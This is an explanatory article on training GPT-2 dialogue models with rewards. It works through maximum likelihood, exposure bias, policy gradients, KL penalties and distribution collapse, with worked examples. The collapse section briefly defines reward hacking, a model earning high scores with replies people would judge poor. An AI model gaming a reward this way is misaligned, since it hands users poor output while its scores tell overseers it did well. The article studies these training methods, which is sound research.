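# Training GPT-2 dialogue models with rewards: sequence generation as reinforcement learning, and how it differs from maximum likelihood

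## GPT-2 as a dialogue model and what maximum likelihood teaches it

A dialogue model is a program that takes the conversation so far and produces the next reply. Most current ones are language models, which are neural networks that write text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each token according to probabilities computed from everything before it. Engineers can train such a network to converse in two ways. In maximum likelihood training, they give it conversations between people and adjust it to assign those people's replies the highest possible probability. In reinforcement learning, they let the network write its own replies, give each a score called a reward, and adjust the network to make high-scoring replies more probable.

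Between 2019 and 2022, many researchers tried using rewards to train GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that ran on modest hardware and could hold a short conversation. They usually started with a model already trained by maximum likelihood and used rewards to fix what they disliked about it. How much needed fixing is partly disputed.

### From a conversation to a string of tokens

GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually a single token and a rare word several. The network that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe takes in up to 1,024 tokens of text and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, 50,257 numbers that sum to one. A small program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network is a decoder, which means that each position draws only on the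 positions before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product of one-step predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The paper lists them as having 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). OpenAI later corrected a counting error, changing the first three figures to 124, 355 and 774 million, so the same model can appear in the literature under two sizes.

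GPT-2 was trained on web pages, so it tends to continue text as a web page would. To make it produce conversation, Zhang, Sun and colleagues at Microsoft (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained it further on Reddit discussions from 2005 to 2017. These discussions branch, and the team used each path from an opening post to a final reply as one training conversation. They removed replies with web links or offensive phrases, as well as the blandest replies, in which 90 percent of the three-word sequences had occurred more than a thousand times. That left 147,116,725 conversations and 1.8 billion words.

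Zhang and colleagues laid the turns of each conversation end to end as one long text and closed it with GPT-2's end-of-text token. Users of the released model put that token after every turn, so that it separates the speakers and also shows when the model has finished its reply. The network needs no new parts. If the history is $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and the reply is $x_{m+1},\dots,x_N$, then

$$p(\text{reply}\mid\text{history})=\prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

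### The loss, and teacher forcing

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=m+1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Suppose a recorded reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, for a total of 3.22. Over 70 percent of the total comes from the second token, so the adjustment mostly makes that token more probable in that context, which lowers the combined probability of the other 50,256 tokens in the vocabulary.

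The context $x_1,\dots,x_{n-1}$ in this formula always comes from the dataset. When the model predicts the fifth token of a reply, its input contains the first four tokens the person wrote, even if the model would have generated different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It is very efficient because the network can process a whole reply in one pass, with a known correct token at every position, without generating any text. But the model never continues its own text during this training.

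### Complaints about likelihood

The oldest complaint about dialogue models trained with maximum likelihood is that their replies are dull. *Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018) describes smaller networks, which preceded GPT-2, that fall back on replies such as "I don't know". A question may have a thousand sensible specific answers, each with a small share of the probability, while a vague answer fits almost any question and gets a larger share. A model can have these probabilities exactly right and still give dull replies if the program that picks the tokens always chooses the most probable one.

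One test of DialoGPT used BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a reply shares with several human replies to the same message. The 345-million-parameter model scored 7.92 percent when a search procedure looked for its most probable reply, and a held-out human reply scored 7.48 percent. Zhang and colleagues' explanation was that the most likely reply tends to lie near the centre of all the possible ones, and so overlaps a little with each. They did not take the higher score to mean that the model conversed better than people.

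Another criticism of maximum likelihood is that its loss ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Training on a recorded exchange teaches the model to predict the third turn from the second, but the loss on the second turn does not depend on the third. The model learns to imitate every reply that survives the filters, whether it was good or bad, and whether it ended the conversation or kept it going. Zhang and colleagues withheld their code for generating replies because the model sometimes produced toxic ones.

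GPT-2 can also repeat itself. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) gave it the first 50 tokens of web texts and had it continue by always taking the most probable token. About 93 percent of the continuations ended in a loop. One, about the game Anki Overdrive, kept repeating "it was a game that was a bit of a hit".

### What better decoding repairs

Decoding is the step that uses the model's probabilities to choose tokens, and it needs no training. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The temperature setting adjusts those probabilities before the draw, spreading them more evenly across tokens when it is above 1 and concentrating them on the most probable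 tokens when it is below 1.

Pure sampling has an obvious weakness, since a vocabulary of 50,257 contains a great many unsuitable tokens, and now and then one comes up. Two common methods cut off this tail:

- Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, for instance the best 10 or 100.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.94 the set may hold two tokens where the next word is nearly certain and hundreds where it is wide open.

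When Chiang and Chen switched from greedy decoding to sampling, with the same model parameters, the share of texts with loops fell from 93 percent to under 1 percent. This held for pure, top-k and nucleus sampling.

Changing the decoding method also reduces dullness, though less completely. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 candidate replies to each message and ranked them with a second model, trained to predict the message from the reply. "I don't know" scores badly because it could answer any message. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a rough measure of variety, rose from 26 percent to 46 percent, compared with 63 percent for people, while BLEU fell slightly. When the team used the same backward score as a training reward, the model learned to repeat what the user had said. Beam search also raised variety, to 49 percent, although it is known for producing repetitive text. This may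 be because the replies averaged about 11 words, which is hardly long enough for a loop to form.

Decoding selects a reply using probabilities that reflect what people on Reddit tended to write, so no decoding method can add information about which replies went well.

### Does exposure bias matter?

The remaining complaint about maximum likelihood is exposure bias, and much of the case for rewards has been based on it. The model is trained only to continue human text, but in use it must continue its own. An odd token makes the context a little unfamiliar, so the next prediction gets worse and errors accumulate. Chiang and Chen trace the idea to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work on self-driving vehicles. A network that has learned from a human driver may be unable to recover once it strays somewhere the human rarely went.

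*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun a popular argument that errors compound as a model generates text. If each token goes wrong with probability *e*, and errors are independent and permanent, a text of *n* tokens stays right with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 percent, a 15-token reply has an 86 percent chance of containing no errors, and a 500-token essay has less than a 1 percent chance. But a model that looks back over its own text can recover from a mistake, and the paper cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a text goes on.

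*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a model's errors build up when it continues its own text. It treats teacher forcing as a case of behaviour cloning, the method of copying an expert from recordings. If the model's average error per token on human text is $\epsilon$, known results put its total error over $T$ tokens of its own text between $T\epsilon$, with no build-up, and $T^2\epsilon$, the worst case. The paper measures build-up as the percentage by which the actual total exceeds $T\epsilon$. The experiment had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens, up to a length of 512, and compared its predictions with those of a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia, which stood in for the ideal writer. Total error grew almost with the square of the length.

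| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (5 texts) | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Top-k (*k* = 100) | 35% | 17% |
| Nucleus (*p* = 0.94) | 49% | 22% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the standard score for language models, correlated poorly with the accumulated error (0.40). It correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997), because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on human text.

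Errors do accumulate in their results, but I would blame training less than they do, because the same trained network produced every row of the table, and the excess error ranges from 25 to 70 percent depending only on how tokens are picked.

Plain sampling at temperature 1 is the fairest test of the training itself, and the figure there is 39 percent. The model that stands in for the ideal writer is also a weak point, because it was itself trained with teacher forcing, so its predictions in strange contexts are not an obvious standard.

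He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a simpler test. If a model writes worse because it is continuing its own text, then replacing that text with human text should make the continuation much better. They trained a network similar to GPT-2 on Wikipedia, gave it openings of 20 to 100 tokens written either by people or by the model, and compared the continuations. Human openings improved the results by 1 or 2 percent, and the gain did not grow much with longer openings. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave the continuations 3.61 after 60 human tokens and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own. Even after openings with the words shuffled, the model drifted back towards sensible text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

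Length and the choice of measure probably explain the gap between 39 percent and 2 percent. Decoding does not, because both teams used plain sampling. Arora and colleagues added up errors over as many as 512 tokens, using a measure that has no upper limit and can rise sharply when the model gives almost no probability to a token the ideal writer favours. The study by He and colleagues looked at the next word, or the next 20, after much shorter openings.

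Loops look like the clearest case of exposure bias, and Chiang and Chen argue that exposure bias is at least part of the cause. Comparing 50 pairs of texts up to the point where the loop began, they could tell GPT-2's from the human one 78 percent of the time, so GPT-2's text had already gone wrong before it started to loop. They also found that the more often a sentence had occurred in the input, even an ordinary one, the more likely GPT-2 was to produce it again. Repetition in the training data is a rival explanation. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training text, and greatly reduced the loops by making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023), a model trained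 on text without repeats did not get stuck in loops even though it was still trained with teacher forcing, which is hard to explain if exposure bias is the only cause.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how much exposure bias matters. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applied Arora's measure to models trained to copy a larger one and still found exposure bias. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a clear effect for audio tokens but says text models may suffer little. In *S²LMR* (2026), a study of document retrieval, training on the model's own noisy predictions did more harm than teacher forcing.

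None of these experiments measured dialogue, and He and colleagues warn that their test would be misleading for it. If someone asks what you did yesterday and the recorded answer is "I watched a movie", giving the model "I watched" reveals most of the answer. A fair test would need people to judge whether "to school" is a good way to finish the model's own "I went", which He and colleagues left for later work. But DialoGPT's replies ran to between 10 and 17 words, which leaves little room for errors to build up. Over a long conversation the model's earlier replies do enter its context, but the user's turns come between them. For short replies, then, exposure bias is a weak reason to use rewards. A much better reason is that the loss doesn't measure a reply's quality or consequences.

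### GPT-2 in 2026

GPT-2 is very small by the standards of 2026 and far behind current systems in everything it does. Those systems are also trained with rewards after they have learned to predict text, so the question is now how to combine likelihood and rewards rather than which to choose. GPT-2 is still used because it needs little compute and is openly available. Chiang and Chen could run each of their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. A student can repeat a reward-training run on the small version many times, changing one setting at a time, which is seldom practical with a large model.

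## Setting up dialogue generation as a decision problem

To train GPT-2 on rewards, engineers must first describe writing a reply as a series of decisions. They usually use a Markov decision process, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out in general form. At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of every action in every state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything relevant from earlier steps.

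GPT-2 needs no rebuilding to fit this description, because its next-token probabilities already are a policy.

### One reply, token by token

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, built a software library for training GPT-2 and similar models with rewards. Its decision process for a single reply has these parts:

| Part | What it is in dialogue |
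|---|---|
| State | The dialogue so far, plus the tokens of the reply already written |
| Action | One token from the vocabulary of 50,257 |
| Policy | GPT-2's probabilities for the next token |
| Transition | Append the chosen token to the state |
| Reward | A score for the finished reply, zero until then |
| Episode | One reply, up to the end-of-text token or a length limit |

The same definition is still in use for far larger models. In the notation of Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, $x$ is the dialogue so far, $y$ is the whole reply and $R(x,y)$ is its score. The reward for writing token $y_t$ in state $s_t$ is

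$$r(s_t,y_t)=\begin{cases}R(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the end-of-text token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rewards of an episode therefore add up to the score of the reply. Many decision problems also have a discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets it to 1, which means no discount. If it were 0.95, a score that arrived 19 tokens after the opening word would count for only 38 percent of its full value in evaluating that word, and there is rarely a reason to give the beginning of a reply less weight.

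A length limit can distort training, depending on how cut-off replies are scored. In Han and Hu's formula, only the end-of-text token earns a score, so a reply cut off at the limit gets zero. If most scores are negative, zero is a good result, and training would favour replies that run to the limit. *Hista and Numca* instead scores a cut-off reply like any other.

The transition is unusual because it is deterministic. Adding "soup" to "Try the" always gives "Try the soup", whereas a robot that turns its wheels may slip. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness lies in the policy. A program can therefore write a thousand different replies to the same message, or go back to the third token and try another, without involving a user.

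The set-up still needs a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) observes that text generation has no built-in equivalent of winning a game, so someone has to supply the score. For replies to tweets, Tai and Chen (2023), in *Empowering NLG*, trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get at least five likes, and used its output, between 0 and 1, as the reward for training GPT-2. The trained model's reply "Yes, I remember this, because I thought of it" scored 1.00, while "Is this how your kids get vaccinated?" scored 0.00. Each score applies to the whole reply and doesn't show which words were responsible for it.

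### Sharing one score among many choices

Researchers call a reward sparse when most steps bring nothing. Suppose a user asks what to order, and GPT-2 writes "Try the soup" and then the end-of-text token. If the four tokens had probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5, the reply had a probability of

$$0.2\times0.1\times0.05\times0.5=0.0005$$

and GPT-2 would write it about once in 2,000 attempts. It earns a reward of 1. Four choices led to that reward, and training has to divide the credit among them.

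The crudest method gives every token full credit for the reward. REINFORCE, the algorithm behind much of today's reward training, does this when a single reward arrives at the end. Williams, who introduced REINFORCE, wrote in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992) that it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps and is especially slow as a result. In the example, "the" gets as much credit as "soup". This error averages out over many samples, because "the" also appears in replies that receive no reward.

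A finer method compares the expected reward before and after each token. Suppose the scorer gives 1 to any reply that starts with "Try the soup" and 0 to everything else:

| Token | Probability | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| soup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| end of text | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

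The advantage is how much better a choice turned out than the average expected from that point. Here "soup" gets 95 percent of the credit and the end-of-text token gets none, which seems right. The toy scorer makes the expected rewards easy to calculate, but in real training they have to be estimated for unfinished replies, usually by a value head (a small output layer added to the network). A bad estimate gives credit to the wrong token.

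### A token, a reply or a turn

One way to avoid estimating the value of a partial reply is to treat the whole reply as a single action. The state is the dialogue so far, the policy picks one complete reply, and the episode ends once that reply is scored. This one-step problem is called a bandit. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that a bandit is the natural description when transitions are deterministic and only complete replies have a real score.

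GPT-2 itself is the same whether the whole reply is treated as one action or each token as a separate action. The probability of the single action is the product of the token probabilities, 0.0005 in the example, and Han and Hu show that the expected reward is the same under either description. The choice matters in practice only when the training method estimates the value of unfinished replies.

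Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether that effort is worthwhile. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise posts and continue dialogues, then used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with reference texts. The two methods below differ mainly in whether an action is a whole reply or a single token. They also use different baselines for the reward. The whole-reply method uses a running average, while the token method uses a learned estimate.

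| Task and model | Wins, whole reply as action | Wins, token as action |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Dialogue, Pythia | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Dialogue, Llama | 55.3% | 52.3% |

These small gaps suggest that valuing partial replies is unnecessary, as the paper claims, but they give little reason to think it does harm. PPO, the token-level method most people used at the time, did far worse on the Llama dialogues, at 32.0 percent. But PPO differs in several other ways, so the choice of action can't explain the whole difference. The experiment also scored only complete texts. A scorer that could rate a reply as it is generated would give token-level methods more information to learn from.

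Neither view is enough when the result depends on the rest of the conversation. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2 in a system that plays the seller in price negotiations based on Craigslist advertisements. Each action is a whole turn, which can be a message, an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, with a price where one is needed. The reward comes at the end of the negotiation and is ten times the sale price divided by the list price, or minus 20 if either side rejects the deal. Selling a $135 phone for $100 earns about 7.4. Telling the buyer that the phone comes with a charger earns no reward by itself, but it may lead to the sale.

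When each action is a whole turn, the next state includes the buyer's answer, so the transition probabilities are no longer known. One buyer may accept and another refuse after reading the same sentence from the seller. These probabilities can't be worked out from the text alone and have to come from recorded conversations, live users or a simulated user.

The buyer also has a spending limit that the seller never sees. Belomestny and colleagues describe this kind of problem as partially observable, meaning that the agent receives only clues about the true state and chooses its actions from the history of those clues. A GPT-2 seller does this by basing its replies on the conversation so far, but the network can take in only 1,024 tokens. Once the conversation exceeds that limit, early turns drop out of the input, along with any price mentioned in them.

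Treating each token as an action is possible in a long conversation, but slow. Ten turns of 20 tokens require 200 choices before the final reward. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that one token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task, while simple imitation of successful conversations took less than a day, though some of that difference comes from the algorithms. Treating each turn as an action cuts the 200 choices to ten, but each is now a choice among an enormous number of possible sentences. Verma and colleagues got around this by having GPT-2 propose five sentences, pairing each with five prices and scoring the 25 combinations. With this method, the seller can never use a good sentence that GPT-2 fails to propose.

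Zhou and colleagues treat both turns and tokens as actions, using two decision processes. In the outer process, each action is a whole turn, and a model learns to estimate how well the conversation will go after it. In the inner process, each action is a token, and that estimate is the reward at the end of the turn. Only the outer process needs replies from a user, so training the inner one is limited only by computing power.

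### When the model writes more than the reply

A system that books restaurants or hotels has to keep track of what the user wants. According to Verma and colleagues, researchers have treated this kind of dialogue as a decision process since the 1990s. Early systems represented states and actions as abstract labels, such as "ask for the price range", and used templates to turn the chosen action into words, so training with rewards could improve the choice of action but not the wording.

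GPT-2 systems write the labels as text. In Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking*, the model produces three things in a row at each turn:

- a belief state, which records the user's requirements so far, for instance a cheap restaurant in the centre
- a system act, which is the label for what to do next, for instance to recommend a place and ask for a time
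- the reply that the user reads.

The episode for one turn contains many tokens that the user never sees. It also includes a step that GPT-2 does not write, in which a program uses the belief state to query a database. This step is deterministic, since the same query to the same database gives the same result.

The belief state also changes the policy's input, which in this system is only the previous belief state, the system's previous reply and the user's latest message, not the full conversation. If GPT-2 omits from the belief state that the hotel must have parking, the requirement may be lost for the rest of the conversation. A mistake in a hidden belief-state token can therefore do more harm than a clumsy phrase in the reply.

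It is not obvious which of these tokens should receive the reward. Liu and colleagues tried three options, training and testing a small version of GPT-2 against a simulated user:

| Tokens that receive the reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood only) | 73.6% |
| System act | 79.6% |
| System act and reply | 77.0% |
| Belief state, system act and reply | 80.8% |

Their explanation for the top score is that one set of parameters produces all three outputs, so training only one output can disrupt the others. The evidence for this is thin. With 1,000 test conversations, chance can easily produce a gap of 1.2 points, and 80.8 is the best of three runs that averaged 80.2. Rewarding the reply as well as the system act lowered the score, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Most of the improvement came with rewarding the system act, the same choice the older systems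 trained.

### Why the search is not hopeless

With a vocabulary of 50,257, the number of possible 20-token replies is

$$50{,}257^{20}\approx 10^{94}$$

Nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish. A policy that picked tokens uniformly at random would write "Try the soup" and stop about once in $6\times10^{18}$ attempts, compared with once in 2,000 in the earlier example. Training has nothing to reinforce until some reply scores better than the rest.

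Williams's 1992 paper concerns networks whose units choose their outputs partly at random, and was not written with language in mind. After each attempt, its algorithm makes the choices that led to an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Williams proved that on average these adjustments point towards a higher expected reward (the formula is given in the comparison with maximum likelihood). The method needs only a score, which can come from any source, rather than a correct answer to copy. But the proof covers only the direction of the adjustments, so it does not guarantee that the network will improve much in a reasonable time.

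That limitation became clear when Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook applied REINFORCE to headline writing, translation and image captioning in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They used networks much smaller than GPT-2 and rewarded overlap with human-written text. REINFORCE never converged when they started from random parameters.

The MIXER method begins with ordinary maximum likelihood training. It then uses REINFORCE for the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps maximum likelihood for the rest. Once the network can handle this, the REINFORCE part grows by another two or three words, and this repeats until it covers the whole sentence. The overlap scores rose from 13.0 to 16.2 for headlines, from 17.7 to 20.7 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 for captions.

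Ranzato and colleagues explain the benefit of the head start through perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. It was about 10,000 for an untrained network and 50 for a trained one. With 50 options per word, there are still about $10^{34}$ possible 20-word sentences, far too many to try. But most samples from a trained model are at least readable and some are better than others, so comparing a handful is enough to show which way to adjust the model.

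A pretrained GPT-2 starts out stronger than those networks did, and later researchers mostly dropped the word-by-word schedule. Ramamurthy and colleagues let the model write complete texts from the beginning, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. They still suspected that choosing among 50,000 tokens made training unstable, and they got steadier results by blocking the improbable ones. Ahmadian and colleagues think vocabulary size matters little, because a pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. Both groups may be right about the models they used, since Ahmadian's were many times larger and a small model like GPT-2 probably leaves more probability on unsuitable tokens.

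Starting from GPT-2 also limits what the model can learn from rewards. If GPT-2 gives an excellent reply a probability of one in a trillion, training will almost certainly never sample that reply, and so never reward it.

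## How the reward objective departs from maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood and reward training both change GPT-2 in small steps that make some replies more probable and others less. The gradient of the objective gives the direction of each step by measuring how fast the objective rises as each parameter increases. The two gradients contain the same basic term but differ in where the replies come from and how much weight each reply gets. Most of the other differences between the methods follow from these two.

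### The two gradients

People answer the dialogue $x$ with the reply $y$ at a frequency of $q(y\mid x)$, and GPT-2 gives the same reply with probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Maximum likelihood training maximises the average log-probability of what people wrote, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J_{\text{ML}}=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Reward training maximises the average reward of what the model writes:

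$$J_{\text{RL}}=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

Here the parameters affect how often each reply comes up, while the reward for a given reply stays fixed. Because $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, we can replace $\nabla p$ with $p\,\nabla\log p$, which gives

$$\nabla J_{\text{RL}}=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This is the policy gradient, which REINFORCE estimates from samples. It uses only the reward's value, so the reward function doesn't have to be differentiable.

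Both formulas contain $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes reply $y$ more probable. Maximum likelihood averages this gradient over replies that people wrote, weighting them equally. The policy gradient instead uses replies the model has just generated and weights each one by its reward.

Engineers can subtract any constant from the reward in the second formula without changing the average gradient. Probabilities always add up to one, so whatever one reply gains the others must lose, and the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta$ over the model's own replies is zero. Engineers usually subtract something close to the average reward, which turns the weight into an advantage. Replies that score below average then become less probable. Without the subtraction, if all rewards are positive, the term for each sampled reply pushes that reply's probability up, even if the reply is bad.

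### One choice between three replies

A user asks, "How was your weekend?" To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that there are only three possible replies and that the reward favours replies that keep the conversation going. GPT-2 turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising the logit $z_i$ changes $\log p_i$ at a rate of $1-p_i$ and the log-probability of every other reply at a rate of $-p_i$. Putting these slopes into the two gradients gives

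$$\frac{\partial J_{\text{ML}}}{\partial z_i}=q_i-p_i\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial J_{\text{RL}}}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average reward, in this case 0.5.

| Reply | Model, $p$ | People, $q$ | Reward | Maximum likelihood gradient | Reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine, thanks." | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | -0.1 | -0.30 |
| "I went hiking." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
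| "I went hiking. How was yours?" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Maximum likelihood doesn't change the probability of "I went hiking" because the model already uses it as often as people do. Training stops once the other two probabilities match as well. Reward training does not depend on how often people give each reply, and it continues until every reply the model still produces earns the same reward. The probability of "I went hiking" rises at first, but once the average reward passes 1, that reply earns less than average and its probability starts to fall.

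Reward training pushes the two hiking replies up equally. The longer one has three times the advantage (1.5 against 0.5), but the model writes the shorter one three times as often, and the factor $p_i$ cancels the difference. The effect is much stronger for rarer replies. If the longer reply had a probability of 0.001 and "Fine, thanks" had 0.699, the reward gradient would be 0.0017 on the longer reply and 0.21 on "I went hiking". Maximum likelihood would push the longer reply up by 0.199, over a hundred times as hard as reward training, because people give that reply with a frequency of 0.2 regardless of how often the model does.

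These figures are averages. The rare reply gets a large update when the model samples it, but a run that samples eight replies to each message will miss it more than 99 percent of the time.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found a similar pattern in models trained with rewards on about 40,000 maths problems. The share of test problems that the models solved at the first attempt rose steadily, but after about 300 steps the share they solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below that of the model before reward training. Sampling kept reinforcing solutions that were already likely, and it produced few correct solutions to learn from where these were rare. They also found that learning to solve some problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. This happens because all the choices in a real network share the same parameters, which the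 formula for a single choice leaves out.

The factor $p_i$ also favours common replies over rare ones of equal merit. Suppose "Fine, thanks" and "I went hiking" both earned 1 and the third reply earned 0. Their gradients would be 0.06 and 0.03, so the more common reply would pull further ahead, and the next step would widen the gap again. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

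$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-\bar r)-p_j(r_j-\bar r)$$

and conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, even among equally good ones. That is a little too strong. If every reply earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would move on average. The feedback needs some worse reply to draw probability from, and it slows down as the worse replies disappear.

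Their remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, which cancels the factor $p_i$. Training then converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards, which are 0, 1/3 and 2/3 in the weekend example. In practice, they estimate the probability of an outcome by counting how often it occurs in a group of samples. This works for tasks with a limited set of outcomes, but in chat, eight sampled replies will usually be eight different strings. Every count is then one, so every reward is multiplied by the same factor and the correction has no effect.

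### Where each objective leads

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum likelihood loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y)=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)+D(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The first part depends only on how varied people's replies are, and training can't change it. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, and a perfectly trained model would reply exactly as people do.

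The order of the two distributions greatly affects the divergence. Suppose a model assigned no probability to the question "How was yours?" and split its probability two to one between the other replies. Its divergence from the human frequencies in the table would be infinite with the data first, because people sometimes give the reply that the model rules out. With the model first, the divergence would be only 0.23, because people often give the replies the model still produces. Researchers call the version with the data first forward KL and the version with the model first reverse KL. Maximum likelihood uses forward KL, so it heavily penalizes a model for omitting a reply that people give.

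Expected reward has no such term. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the best reply, or on several replies that tie for best. In the example, that means always asking "How was yours?" Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two better-known problems, reward hacking and insufficient exploration. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores with replies that people would judge poor, whereas distribution collapse would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. It would also occur if training tried every possible reply, so more exploration wouldn't prevent it.

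In this argument, collapse means that a policy that maximised the reward perfectly would give the same reply every time it saw a given message. It could still answer a question about weekends differently from a question about soup. If a trained GPT-2 gives the same answer to everything, something else has gone wrong as well, such as a reward that scores one phrase highly in any context.

Giving only one reply per message is a loss in some uses but not in others. Someone who asks for a hotel's postcode wants the same answer every time, but a companion chatbot that always answers "I'm bored" with the same sentence is tiresome. Korbak and colleagues accept that one might want only the single best output when the input is fixed. They still argue for keeping the whole distribution, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a decoding method that uses all of it can beat the single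 most likely output.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

To prevent collapse, engineers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$J_\beta(p)=\sum_y p(y)R(y)-\beta\,D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a few lines. First, collect everything under one sum:

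$$J_\beta(p)=-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, fixes that and gives

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\qquad\qquad J_\beta(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Since $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy is $p^*$ itself, where the divergence is zero. Reward training with a KL penalty therefore matches the policy to a target distribution, as maximum likelihood does. But the target is a reweighted version of the reference model instead of a record of human replies, and the policy is the first argument of the divergence instead of the second.

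With the model's original probabilities as the reference, the targets for the weekend example are:

| Penalty | "Fine, thanks." | "I went hiking." | "... How was yours?" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
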